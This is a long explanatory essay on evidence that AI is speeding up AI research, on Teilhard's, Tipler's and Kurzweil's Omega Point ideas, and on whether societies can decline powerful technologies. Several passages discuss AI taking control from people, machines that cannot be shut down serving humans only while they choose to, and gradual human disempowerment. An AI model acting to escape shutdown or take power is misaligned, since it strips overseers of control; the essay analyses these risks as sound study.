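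Progress has since sped up. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At the old rate, models would have gone from one hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

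The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could more than double them or cut them by more than half.

METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar split in its own data, with the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics.

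OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how much of the real work that the company's researchers hand to agents gets finished. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore finished a larger share of the longer tasks in October than of the shorter ones in March.

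| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks agents finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so these results don't come from a fixed test. As Infobae notes in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The results could overstate or understate the improvement, because people may avoid giving agents hopeless jobs or may give better agents harder ones.

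Still, agents that finish about half of three-hour jobs fall far short of the 27 hours in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google are a better guide than METR's trend because real work is messier than tests a computer can grade. He finds that the length of job OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion had predicted.

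The most relevant evidence for Walsh's objection is who came up with the new ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers working on the main phase of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in the other areas still attributed all the main ideas to people. These anecdotes are examples of AI improving how AI learns, which Walsh had not seen in 2016, but they are too few to establish a trend.

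### Has AI research itself sped up?

Agents can do a lot of work without making models improve faster. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day, eleven times as much as in May. TechRadar notes in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that such activity doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

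The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's researchers examined internal test scores, computing records and staff surveys from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test results showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

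Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

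Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. But they could still be consistent with a twofold speed-up. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes about twice as fast. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code was as good and as concise as before, each researcher's total output at least doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

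The other leading companies have reported much less. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch estimates that the industry has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent higher, and the two figures don't cover the same models.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* explains that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one new model's unusually good scores to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told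 an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. AI may have become more useful in the meantime, but the index is better evidence than his remark.

Even a confirmed doubling at Anthropic wouldn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because in Jones's equation extra labour raises the growth rate whatever β is. If r is below 1, the rate jumps when AI adds research labour, then falls as ideas get harder to find.

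### Two readings of the evidence

Some observers expect an explosion soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasizes that METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing for the next 12 months, including for experiments. METR had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that the company's AI would lead its research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

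In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and predict that it will keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work. They expect people and organizations, which change slowly, to determine how fast AI affects the world.

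METR's judgement tasks are one way to tell who is right. If skill at checkable work doesn't carry over to judgement, models will keep failing to design useful tests even as their time horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling. If it does carry over, models should start to succeed within a few doublings, and researchers should credit AI with a growing share of the core ideas.

Another test is to compare AI companies with different numbers of chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, the companies with the most chips should improve their models fastest, however many agents the others run. If labour matters more, a company with better agents could pull ahead without more chips.

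The most direct test is whether progress keeps speeding up from one generation of models to the next when computing power grows no faster than before, but current measurements are too rough for this. In the worked example, two doublings of efficiency raise the growth rate by 32 percent if r is 1.2 and lower it by 24 percent if r is 0.8. Starting from Anthropic's 1.9, the speed-up would become about 2.5 or about 1.4, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers nearly all of that range. After ten doublings, the growth rate would be either four times as high or a quarter as high, a difference that would be easy to detect.

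## Would an Omega Point make human affairs obsolete?

An Omega Point is a supposed final state in which all minds come together. The two best-known versions come from a priest and a physicist, and there is no good evidence for either. If either were right, human lives would still not become worthless. They could matter as much as before even if people could not foresee the future, had little say in it or had no paid work.

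Kurzweil's account of history ends in something similar, and people who expect a singularity often add that it will make humanity obsolete.

### Teilhard's union of minds

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist on the team that dug up the skull of Peking Man in 1929. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in Peking between 1938 and 1940. The Catholic Church suppressed many of his writings, and the book came out only after his death.

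Teilhard starts from the observation that animals with more complicated nervous systems seem to have richer mental lives. He turns this into a law of the universe, in which matter keeps arranging itself into more complex forms and consciousness grows with the complexity. He doesn't believe that consciousness can appear from nothing, so he supposes that every particle has a trace of it, too faint to detect.

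In human beings, consciousness became able to reflect on itself. Teilhard ranks this event with the origin of life, because thought then spread around the planet as a new layer on top of the living one. He calls this layer the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. It grows through teaching and tradition, which change much faster than genes. Vidal (2021), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, notes that Teilhard was writing just before the 1950s, when human activity began to change the whole planet much faster.

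Teilhard next argues that humanity converges. Other animal groups keep branching into separate species. People also spread out, but on a round planet they eventually meet again, and research, trade and machines tie them together. If evolution is an ascent towards consciousness, he reasons, it should end in a supreme consciousness, which he calls Omega. He thinks Omega must already exist, because only love can unite people without crushing them, and nobody can love something that lies entirely in the distant future. In his view, it must also be independent of the Earth, or everything evolution had gained would vanish with the planet.

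At the end, in Teilhard's account, humanity as a whole reflects on itself at a single point, and mind leaves its material base to join Omega, which he identifies with God. He describes two ways this could happen. In one, people have conquered disease, hunger and hatred, and the union is peaceful. In the other, evil grows alongside good until humanity splits over whether to accept Omega, and only part of it joins. He gives no date but expects an immense period before the end, because he considers humanity newborn compared with the main animal groups, which have lasted some 80 million years on average.

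Teilhard insists that individuals survive the union, so the Omega Point he imagined would fulfil human affairs rather than make them obsolete. In his view, the cells of a body, the members of a team and two people in love all become more distinct by joining together, and minds in Omega would too. He wrote that Communism and Nazism, the wrong kind of union, had produced "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood". He also wanted a "nobly human" form of eugenics, which is hard to reconcile with his respect for every person.

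### A famous attack and a recent defence

The best-known criticism is a 1961 review of *The Phenomenon of Man* by the British biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar, who accused Teilhard of cheating with words. Teilhard presents his book as a scientific treatise, but he uses "energy", "force" and "tension" as metaphors while relying on their scientific authority. He adds a second, psychic kind of energy that scientists have never detected. He treats consciousness sometimes as this energy, sometimes as its effect and sometimes as a dimension.

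Two of Medawar's objections concern the argument itself. He found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main direction. Teilhard sees an ascent towards bigger brains, but he has to leave out plants, and insects are hard to fit in. Medawar also denied that complexity is a single quantity that could rise in geometrical progression, as Teilhard claims. This second objection also applies to Kurzweil's doubling time for the progress of technology as a whole.

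The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later explained, in *Full House* (1996), how evolution can look like an ascent without having a direction. Life began about as simple as living things can be. If lineages change at random, they have plenty of room to become more complex and hardly any to become simpler. The complexity of the most complex organism alive therefore tends to rise over time, even though most organisms are still bacteria.

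The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson (2023), in *Reintroducing Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to modern evolutionary science*, credits Teilhard with ideas that biologists took up only decades later. Teilhard treated culture as a second system of inheritance, which researchers began to model mathematically around 1980. He noticed that people partly steer cultural evolution by trying things out and keeping what works. He also saw that small societies keep merging into larger ones. Teilhard thought that only humans merge in this way, but Wilson points out that the complex cells of plants and animals began as cooperating communities of bacteria.

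This correction helps Teilhard, because it makes merging a repeated pattern in the history of life. But Wilson's explanation of the pattern creates a problem for the last step. In his account, groups become highly cooperative when they compete with other groups and find ways to suppress cheating among their own members. A single worldwide society would have no rivals, so the merger Teilhard needs would lack the cause of the earlier ones. Cheating would also remain a danger. Bodies have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve defences against cells that multiply at the expense of the rest, and people still get cancer. Wilson doesn't think a good outcome will be automatic, and believes people must work for it.

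Wilson makes a fair case for the noosphere, but not for Omega. Teilhard expects Omega because he thinks the universe would otherwise make no sense. He accepts that a comet, a war or a plague could in theory wipe out humanity, but rules them all out because nothing could replace us. Being irreplaceable is a reason to hope that humanity survives, but it doesn't make any of these disasters less likely.

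### Tipler's collapsing universe

The American physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's term for a theory that he presented as pure physics. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued roughly as follows:

1. A living thing is a system that processes information, so a mind is a program that could run on many kinds of hardware.
2. The universe will stop expanding and collapse.
3. Long before the collapse is complete, our descendants will have spread through the whole universe with machines that copy themselves.
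4. They will steer the collapse so that the universe shrinks at different rates in different directions. This keeps all regions in contact and creates temperature differences that supply energy.
5. The energy rises without limit, so infinitely many computing steps take place before the end.
6. With unlimited computing power, the last minds will simulate everyone who has ever lived, and the dead will live again.

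The fifth step is the most surprising, but the arithmetic behind it is simple. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to the temperature. In a simple model of an uneven collapse, halving the size of the universe doubles the temperature, so each computing step needs twice as much energy. But the energy stored in the unevenness rises eightfold. Each halving therefore provides enough energy for about four times as many steps as the one before, and infinitely many halvings take place before the end. The minds inside would have infinitely many thoughts and never experience a last one, even though the collapse would take a finite time by the clock.

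For the sixth step, Tipler uses a limit from quantum physics on how much information fits into a finite space. A human body can hold at most about 10⁴⁵ bits, so the number of possible people is finite, though enormous. Even if no trace of a dead person remained, the last minds could be sure to include that person by simulating every possible one. Tipler holds that an exact copy of a person is that person.

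Many philosophers would dispute this, and the method has another flaw. A list of all possible people includes billions of versions of you with slightly wrong memories, along with people who never lived. Nothing in the list marks the real ones, so the last minds would create a vast crowd that included the dead but would never know which people in it had actually lived.

The far-future beings would also have to want to resurrect everyone. Tipler argues that they would be benevolent and that doing so would take only a tiny fraction of their resources. But needing few resources doesn't guarantee that they would do it. Road builders don't move every ants' nest out of the way, even though that would take only a tiny fraction of their budget.

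The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing the book in *Nature*, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". The physicist David Deutsch took the cosmology seriously in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) but rejected the theology Tipler had built on it.

A year later, in 1998, two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, the universe will never collapse. Distant galaxies will pass permanently out of contact, and the energy available to any civilization will run down, so steps 2, 4 and 5 fail.

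Tipler replied in later papers that life will stop the acceleration of the universe's expansion, which he attributes to a field that hasn't settled into its lowest energy state. He argues that our descendants will turn ordinary matter into energy to power their spacecraft and computers, and that doing this on a large enough scale will let the field settle and the universe collapse. He adds that a universe that expanded forever would violate a basic principle of quantum theory, because evaporating black holes would destroy information.

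Nobody has observed the process Tipler needs. Life would also have to carry it out across the universe, but galaxies more than about 17 billion light years away are already out of reach if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Most physicists think black holes can evaporate without destroying information, so they see no need for a collapse. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported signs that the acceleration may be weakening. That makes the fate of the universe less certain than it seemed, but for the universe to collapse, the expansion would have to stop and reverse.

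Tipler did at least make testable predictions. He expected the Higgs boson, a particle then undiscovered, to have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts, but CERN found it in 2012 with a mass of 125. He started from the premise that life must go on forever and that physics must allow it. Teilhard had reasoned in much the same way about humanity.

### Kurzweil's sixth epoch

Kurzweil divides history into six epochs by where information is stored. In the first four, it is stored in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, which begins with the singularity, it is stored in a combination of technology and human intelligence. In the sixth, the universe "wakes up". Fisher and Severini quote his prediction that intelligence will spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe, rearranging matter and energy to compute as well as possible.

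The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, groups Kurzweil with Teilhard and the philosopher Hegel, who all believed that history is heading for a fixed end, as an acorn grows into an oak. Fisher and Severini mention a possible direct historical link between Teilhard and the singularity movement. Kurzweil writes of the "purpose" of technological change and calls the singularity our "destiny". Bess objects that nobody could test such a belief without standing outside history to see the whole of it. He also finds no sense of tragedy in Kurzweil. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that could have ended this progression well before the fifth epoch.

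Bess is right about destiny, though Kurzweil's dates and growth rates can be tested separately. But Bess overstates the likeness when he writes that Teilhard, like Kurzweil, wanted to fill all matter with mind. Teilhard expected mind to leave matter behind, and he expected this to happen on Earth. He briefly considered whether humanity might reach other planets or contact other minds, but thought it too unlikely to dwell on.

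| | Teilhard | Tipler | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings it about | growing complexity, and love | life steering the collapse of the universe | technology that builds better technology |
| When | after an immense period | in the last moments of the universe | after the singularity, which he dates to 2045 |
| What happens to matter | mind leaves it | it collapses with the universe | it becomes part of a computer |

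Kurzweil and Teilhard also disagree about God. When a documentary film-maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Teilhard thought God must already exist, because otherwise nothing would draw minds together.

The sixth epoch doesn't require a collapsing universe or infinite computing, so it is easier to believe than Tipler's theory. But it would be slow, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy. The universe's accelerating expansion also puts most other galaxies permanently out of reach. Kurzweil hopes that a future intelligence will find a way around the speed of light. Unless it does, a singularity in 2045 would leave nearly all of the universe unaffected for millions of years.

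### Four meanings of "obsolete"

People who say that a singularity or an Omega Point will make human affairs obsolete may mean any of four things:

1. Human affairs will become unpredictable.
2. People will lose influence over what happens.
3. Human work will lose its economic use.
4. Human lives will lose their value.

The first three are largely independent. Slaves in ancient Rome did useful work and had almost no influence. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court their votes. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the world of 2026, but people then did much to shape it.

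None of the first three claims implies the fourth. A newborn baby can't predict anything, has no power and does no work, but her life is not worthless. We also think that the life of a man in his last week matters, though he is too ill to work or make decisions and, unlike the baby, will never be able to. To get from the first three claims to the fourth, you have to add a premise, such as that a life is worth only what it produces or controls, which few people would accept about their own parents.

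The first three could still do great harm. People who have lost all influence may be treated badly, and a life can go badly without losing its value. So it matters how likely each one is.

### How far can we see?

Vinge gave the strongest version of the first claim. He wrote that superhuman intelligence puts "an opaque wall across the future" and compared our understanding of such minds to a goldfish's understanding of us.

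In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate about Vinge's concept of a singularity because, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he wanted it examined with more focus than usual. He invited 34 people to comment, including Tipler and Good, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then argued with him on a mailing list for two weeks.

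Hanson rejected the comparison of humans to goldfish, which can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Since humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, he saw no reason why somebody couldn't explain a new kind of mind to us. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as it always has, and asked Vinge to give up the image of a wall.

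Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about over another. But he thought some things were predictable. For example, a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Its behaviour would also depend on its values, which its makers could influence.

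Hal Finney, a programmer, accepted for the sake of argument that we would be like insects to such minds. But he replied that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived very successfully alongside us. We might likewise foresee the few things about superhuman minds that affect our survival. This reply is clever but not very comforting, because the habits that helped fleas live with people for thousands of years did not help them foresee insecticide.

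In his answer, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued progress, and it would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This is a much weaker claim than that of a wall. Hanson complained that the concept now seemed to mean little more than that big changes will come when superhuman minds do. Vinge also ranked a very sudden singularity as the most likely outcome and no singularity as the second most likely, since people might never learn to manage such complex software.

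Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that we crossed this threshold long ago. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a large company can do things too complicated for any of its employees to grasp. If incomprehensible achievements made human affairs obsolete, this would already have happened. But a company is made of people and can't do much without them. A machine that needs no people would be a bigger change, mainly because it would change who holds power.

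### Who stays in charge?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they can shut it down. Yet he writes that civilization "will remain human", because machine intelligence will grow out of human designs and continue our civilization. He expects people who remain unenhanced to see superhuman minds as "transcendent servants" that use a trivial part of their power to meet these people's needs.

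The two parts of this view are hard to reconcile. If nobody can dismiss the machines, they will serve us only for as long as they want to. Their descent from humans doesn't settle how they would treat us either, since people descend from apes and have driven most of the other apes towards extinction. Kurzweil is right that serving us would take a trivial share of the machines' capacity. He expects machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100, so even a billionth of it would be a million billion times more powerful than ours. But like Tipler, he treats the smallness of that share as a reason to expect generosity.

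People could also lose influence without a superhuman mind taking it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AI takes over these roles one by one, institutions can gradually stop serving human interests without anyone planning it. Each loss makes the next more likely. A company that no longer needs workers has more money to spend on lobbying, and a government that no longer needs workers' taxes has less reason to resist that lobbying.

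States that live on oil revenue give some idea of how this might work. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and many are undemocratic. Norway has plenty of oil and remains one of the most democratic countries, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil in 1969. So institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens, at least if they are strong beforehand. However, Norway still needs Norwegians as doctors, police officers and soldiers, and no country has yet reached the point where the state doesn't need its people's work at all.

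One possible safeguard is to let AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, but never let it govern. This line is harder to maintain for a whole society than for a single car, because governing consists largely of tasks. AI systems could summarize the evidence for judges, decide who gets a loan, draft laws and brief the ministers who vote on them, while a person still signed every document. After some years, though, the people signing might no longer know enough to refuse. Kulveit and his colleagues describe this kind of drift, which could happen even under a promise that no AI will govern.

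People can delegate a task they can't do themselves and still keep influence over it if they can check the results, switch to someone else and punish failure. Airline passengers typically can't fly an aeroplane, but they choose the destination, and regulators can ground an airline. The same conditions would have to hold for AI, and checking the results will get harder as the systems become more capable than the people checking them.

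### Work and worth

Teilhard expected machines to take over much of the work, and he welcomed this because it would free people for what he thought mattered most. He imagined a world of growing leisure in which ordinary people, not only professional scientists, would spend their days trying to discover something. He thought it barbaric that all the world's pure research received less money each year than one large warship.

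Horses are a less encouraging precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries had replaced them and their owners stopped breeding them. People who lost their economic use would be in a far better position than the horses if they kept their property, their votes and their ability to object, none of which the horses had. The main danger in losing our work is therefore that we might lose our influence along with it.

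Some people would find life emptier even in comfort, because they want to achieve things that nobody else could have done for them. A medical researcher who hopes to cure a disease would lose that chance if a machine cured it first. The loss matters less in many other pursuits. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player, yet enormous numbers of people still play chess because they care about their own games and their opponents.

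We have never judged the value of one another's lives by comparison with the ablest mind around. John von Neumann's birth in Budapest in December 1903, for example, did not make the lives of other people there less valuable. The belief that superior minds would make human lives worthless assumes that a life's value does depend on that comparison.

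## Can a society decline a technology that gives power to whoever builds it?

Societies have turned down many valuable technologies, some for decades, so a technology isn't inevitable just because it is useful. They have been much less successful at turning down technologies that promise a decisive military advantage. In those cases, restraint has depended on how much the builder really stood to gain and on whether rivals could check on one another.

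### The argument that somebody will always build it

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban, because a country that gave up the economic or military advantages of automation would only hand them to somebody else. He thought safety rules would fail for the same reason, since a machine with rules strict enough to work would be less capable than one without them, and competitors would choose the more capable machine even though it was more dangerous.

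This argument holds only if a rival can go ahead, wants to, and gains an advantage by doing so. During the covid pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that these vaccines were less effective, because the best medical research was still in the West. The more cautious Western countries kept their lead despite the delay.

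Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He gives no date, so the conjecture would still hold if a ban delayed a technology by 200 years. But it implies that a ban on one technology will eventually fail if research continues everywhere else. One good reason to expect this is that general progress makes the forbidden step easier every year, until a company can do what once required a government. However, nobody can test a claim about what will happen "eventually", and Bostrom's condition allows that people could stop scientific and technological work.

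David Chalmers's argument for superintelligence assumes that no obstacle gets in the way. He named two obstacles that depend on human choice, and Vinge has to rule out both. One is disinclination, meaning that people who could build superhuman machines might not want to. The other is active prevention, meaning that others might stop them.

### Two versions of a race

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a powerful technology or hold back. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B.

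| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is essentially the situation Vinge describes.

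Now suppose the technology might escape control. If anyone builds it, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both states with a payoff of −20. A state that builds alone can then expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. The other payoffs change in the same way, except when neither state builds.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2.5 |
| A builds | 2.5, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

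If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2.5. So restraint is stable once both sides practise it. But a race is also stable, because if B builds, A loses less by joining in. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is at least 64 percent sure that B will.

Inspections can provide that confidence, but this gets harder with more rivals. If A is 95 percent sure that each of ten rivals will hold back, and the rivals act independently, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 60 percent. A technology that only a few states can afford is therefore easier to decline than one that many can afford.

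Both sides also need to take the danger seriously. Building alone becomes worse than mutual restraint only if the chance of catastrophe is above 8 percent. A government that estimates it at 5 percent is still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival is not. But a second project may add to the danger. If each project has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two projects raise the risk to 19 percent, and a state that joins the race has an expected payoff of about −3 instead of −2. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other side does.

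Checking can help even in the original prisoner's dilemma. If B would notice A's project early enough to catch up, A must choose between a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for a race. A would gain by building only if it could keep the work secret until it was too late for B to catch up.

### Joy against Kurzweil

The best-known case for relinquishment, the deliberate decision not to develop a technology, is Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired (2000). Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms). All three might produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit. Companies were developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Nuclear weapons also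 require uranium, which has to be mined, while these technologies depend on ideas, which can be copied for free.

Joy also considered building defences against these technologies, but thought the defences would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that people should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, though he did not say exactly which research should stop.

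His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. Developing them took enormous effort, but hostile states or terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer without them. This reverses Vinge's reasoning, because when a technology is hard to invent but easy to copy, the country that builds it first may mostly be helping its enemies.

Joy accepted that checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests and measure radioactivity, but the newer technologies have commercial and military uses that are hard to tell apart. Inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to be willing to risk their careers by reporting violations.

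Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real and said he had helped to bring them to Joy's attention, but he objected to the breadth of Joy's proposal. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it comes from many separate projects that all make things smaller. In his view, abandoning a broad field would be "economic suicide" and would deny treatments to people with cancer. It would also drive the work underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) added that nobody could stop these technologies without a totalitarian system.

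Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, proposed that engineers should never build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another proposal would require self-copying machines to fetch the instructions for each copy from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. Kurzweil relied on defence against the remaining dangers. He pointed out that the harm from computer viruses was far less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks, because people kept improving the protection against viruses.

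Kurzweil's case for narrow bans is strong, because people who can get most of the benefits legally have little reason to cheat. His warning about underground work is weaker, because secret projects have fewer people, less equipment and nobody outside to point out their mistakes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and it used nerve gas when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. But governments can hide much more than a cult can. IEET's *Open the Future* rejects the idea that technology is inevitable, yet warns that attempts to prevent a singularity would leave the work to secretive agencies and global corporations.

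A narrow ban also needs a clear line between what is dangerous and what is useful. Engineers could leave self-copying out of a tiny machine and it would still be useful. But in an AI system that is better than people at research, the dangerous ability is the one customers want to buy. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), Kurzweil explained why he had not signed a call to pause the training of AI "more powerful than GPT-4". He found the criterion too vague to be practical, and thought that those who paused might fall far behind others.

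### What societies have given up

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, though many at the time thought them inevitable. The cases below differ a good deal in how tempting the technology was.

| Technology | What people gave up | For how long | Enforcement | Who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
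| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | The riskiest experiments | About seven months from July 1974, then strict rules for several years | Agreement among scientists, then conditions on US research grants | A California laboratory broke the grant rules in 1977 |
| Human cloning | Cloned babies | Since the late 1990s | Laws in dozens of countries, medical ethics | Nobody, as far as we know |
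| Germline editing (gene changes that children inherit) | Babies with edited genes | Since the 2010s, when it became practical | National laws, professional norms | He Jiankui in China, 2018 |
| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiles | United States since 1969, treaty members since 1975 | A treaty without inspectors | The Soviet Union on a huge scale, South Africa on a small one |
| Nuclear power | Power stations | Italy since 1987; Germany decided in 2011 and finished in 2023 | Law and licensing | Nobody |
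| Mirror life | Bacteria made of mirror-image molecules | Since December 2024 | Scientists' own promises | Nobody, as far as we know |

Biologists delayed recombinant DNA research rather than refusing it. A group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, because new bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that matched the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules conditions for its grants, then relaxed them as the work proved safer than feared.

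The commercial rewards were very large, but most became clear only after the scientists had agreed to wait. By 1977, laboratories were racing to copy the insulin gene in bacteria. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, carried the gene on a ring of DNA that the institutes had not yet approved for that use. The team said it had destroyed the material and started again.

Cloning and germline editing offer little power to the country that allows them. A cloned or edited child takes about twenty years to grow up, and early attempts would probably harm some of the children. He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He broke the norm against germline editing but gained no advantage that other countries felt they had to match. The restraint may not last, because several American start-ups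 have been working towards edited babies since 2025.

Biological weapons offered a military advantage, though a smaller one than it first seemed. When President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as anthrax, smallpox and plague. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for the deaths of more than 60 people in 1979, which were caused by an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk.

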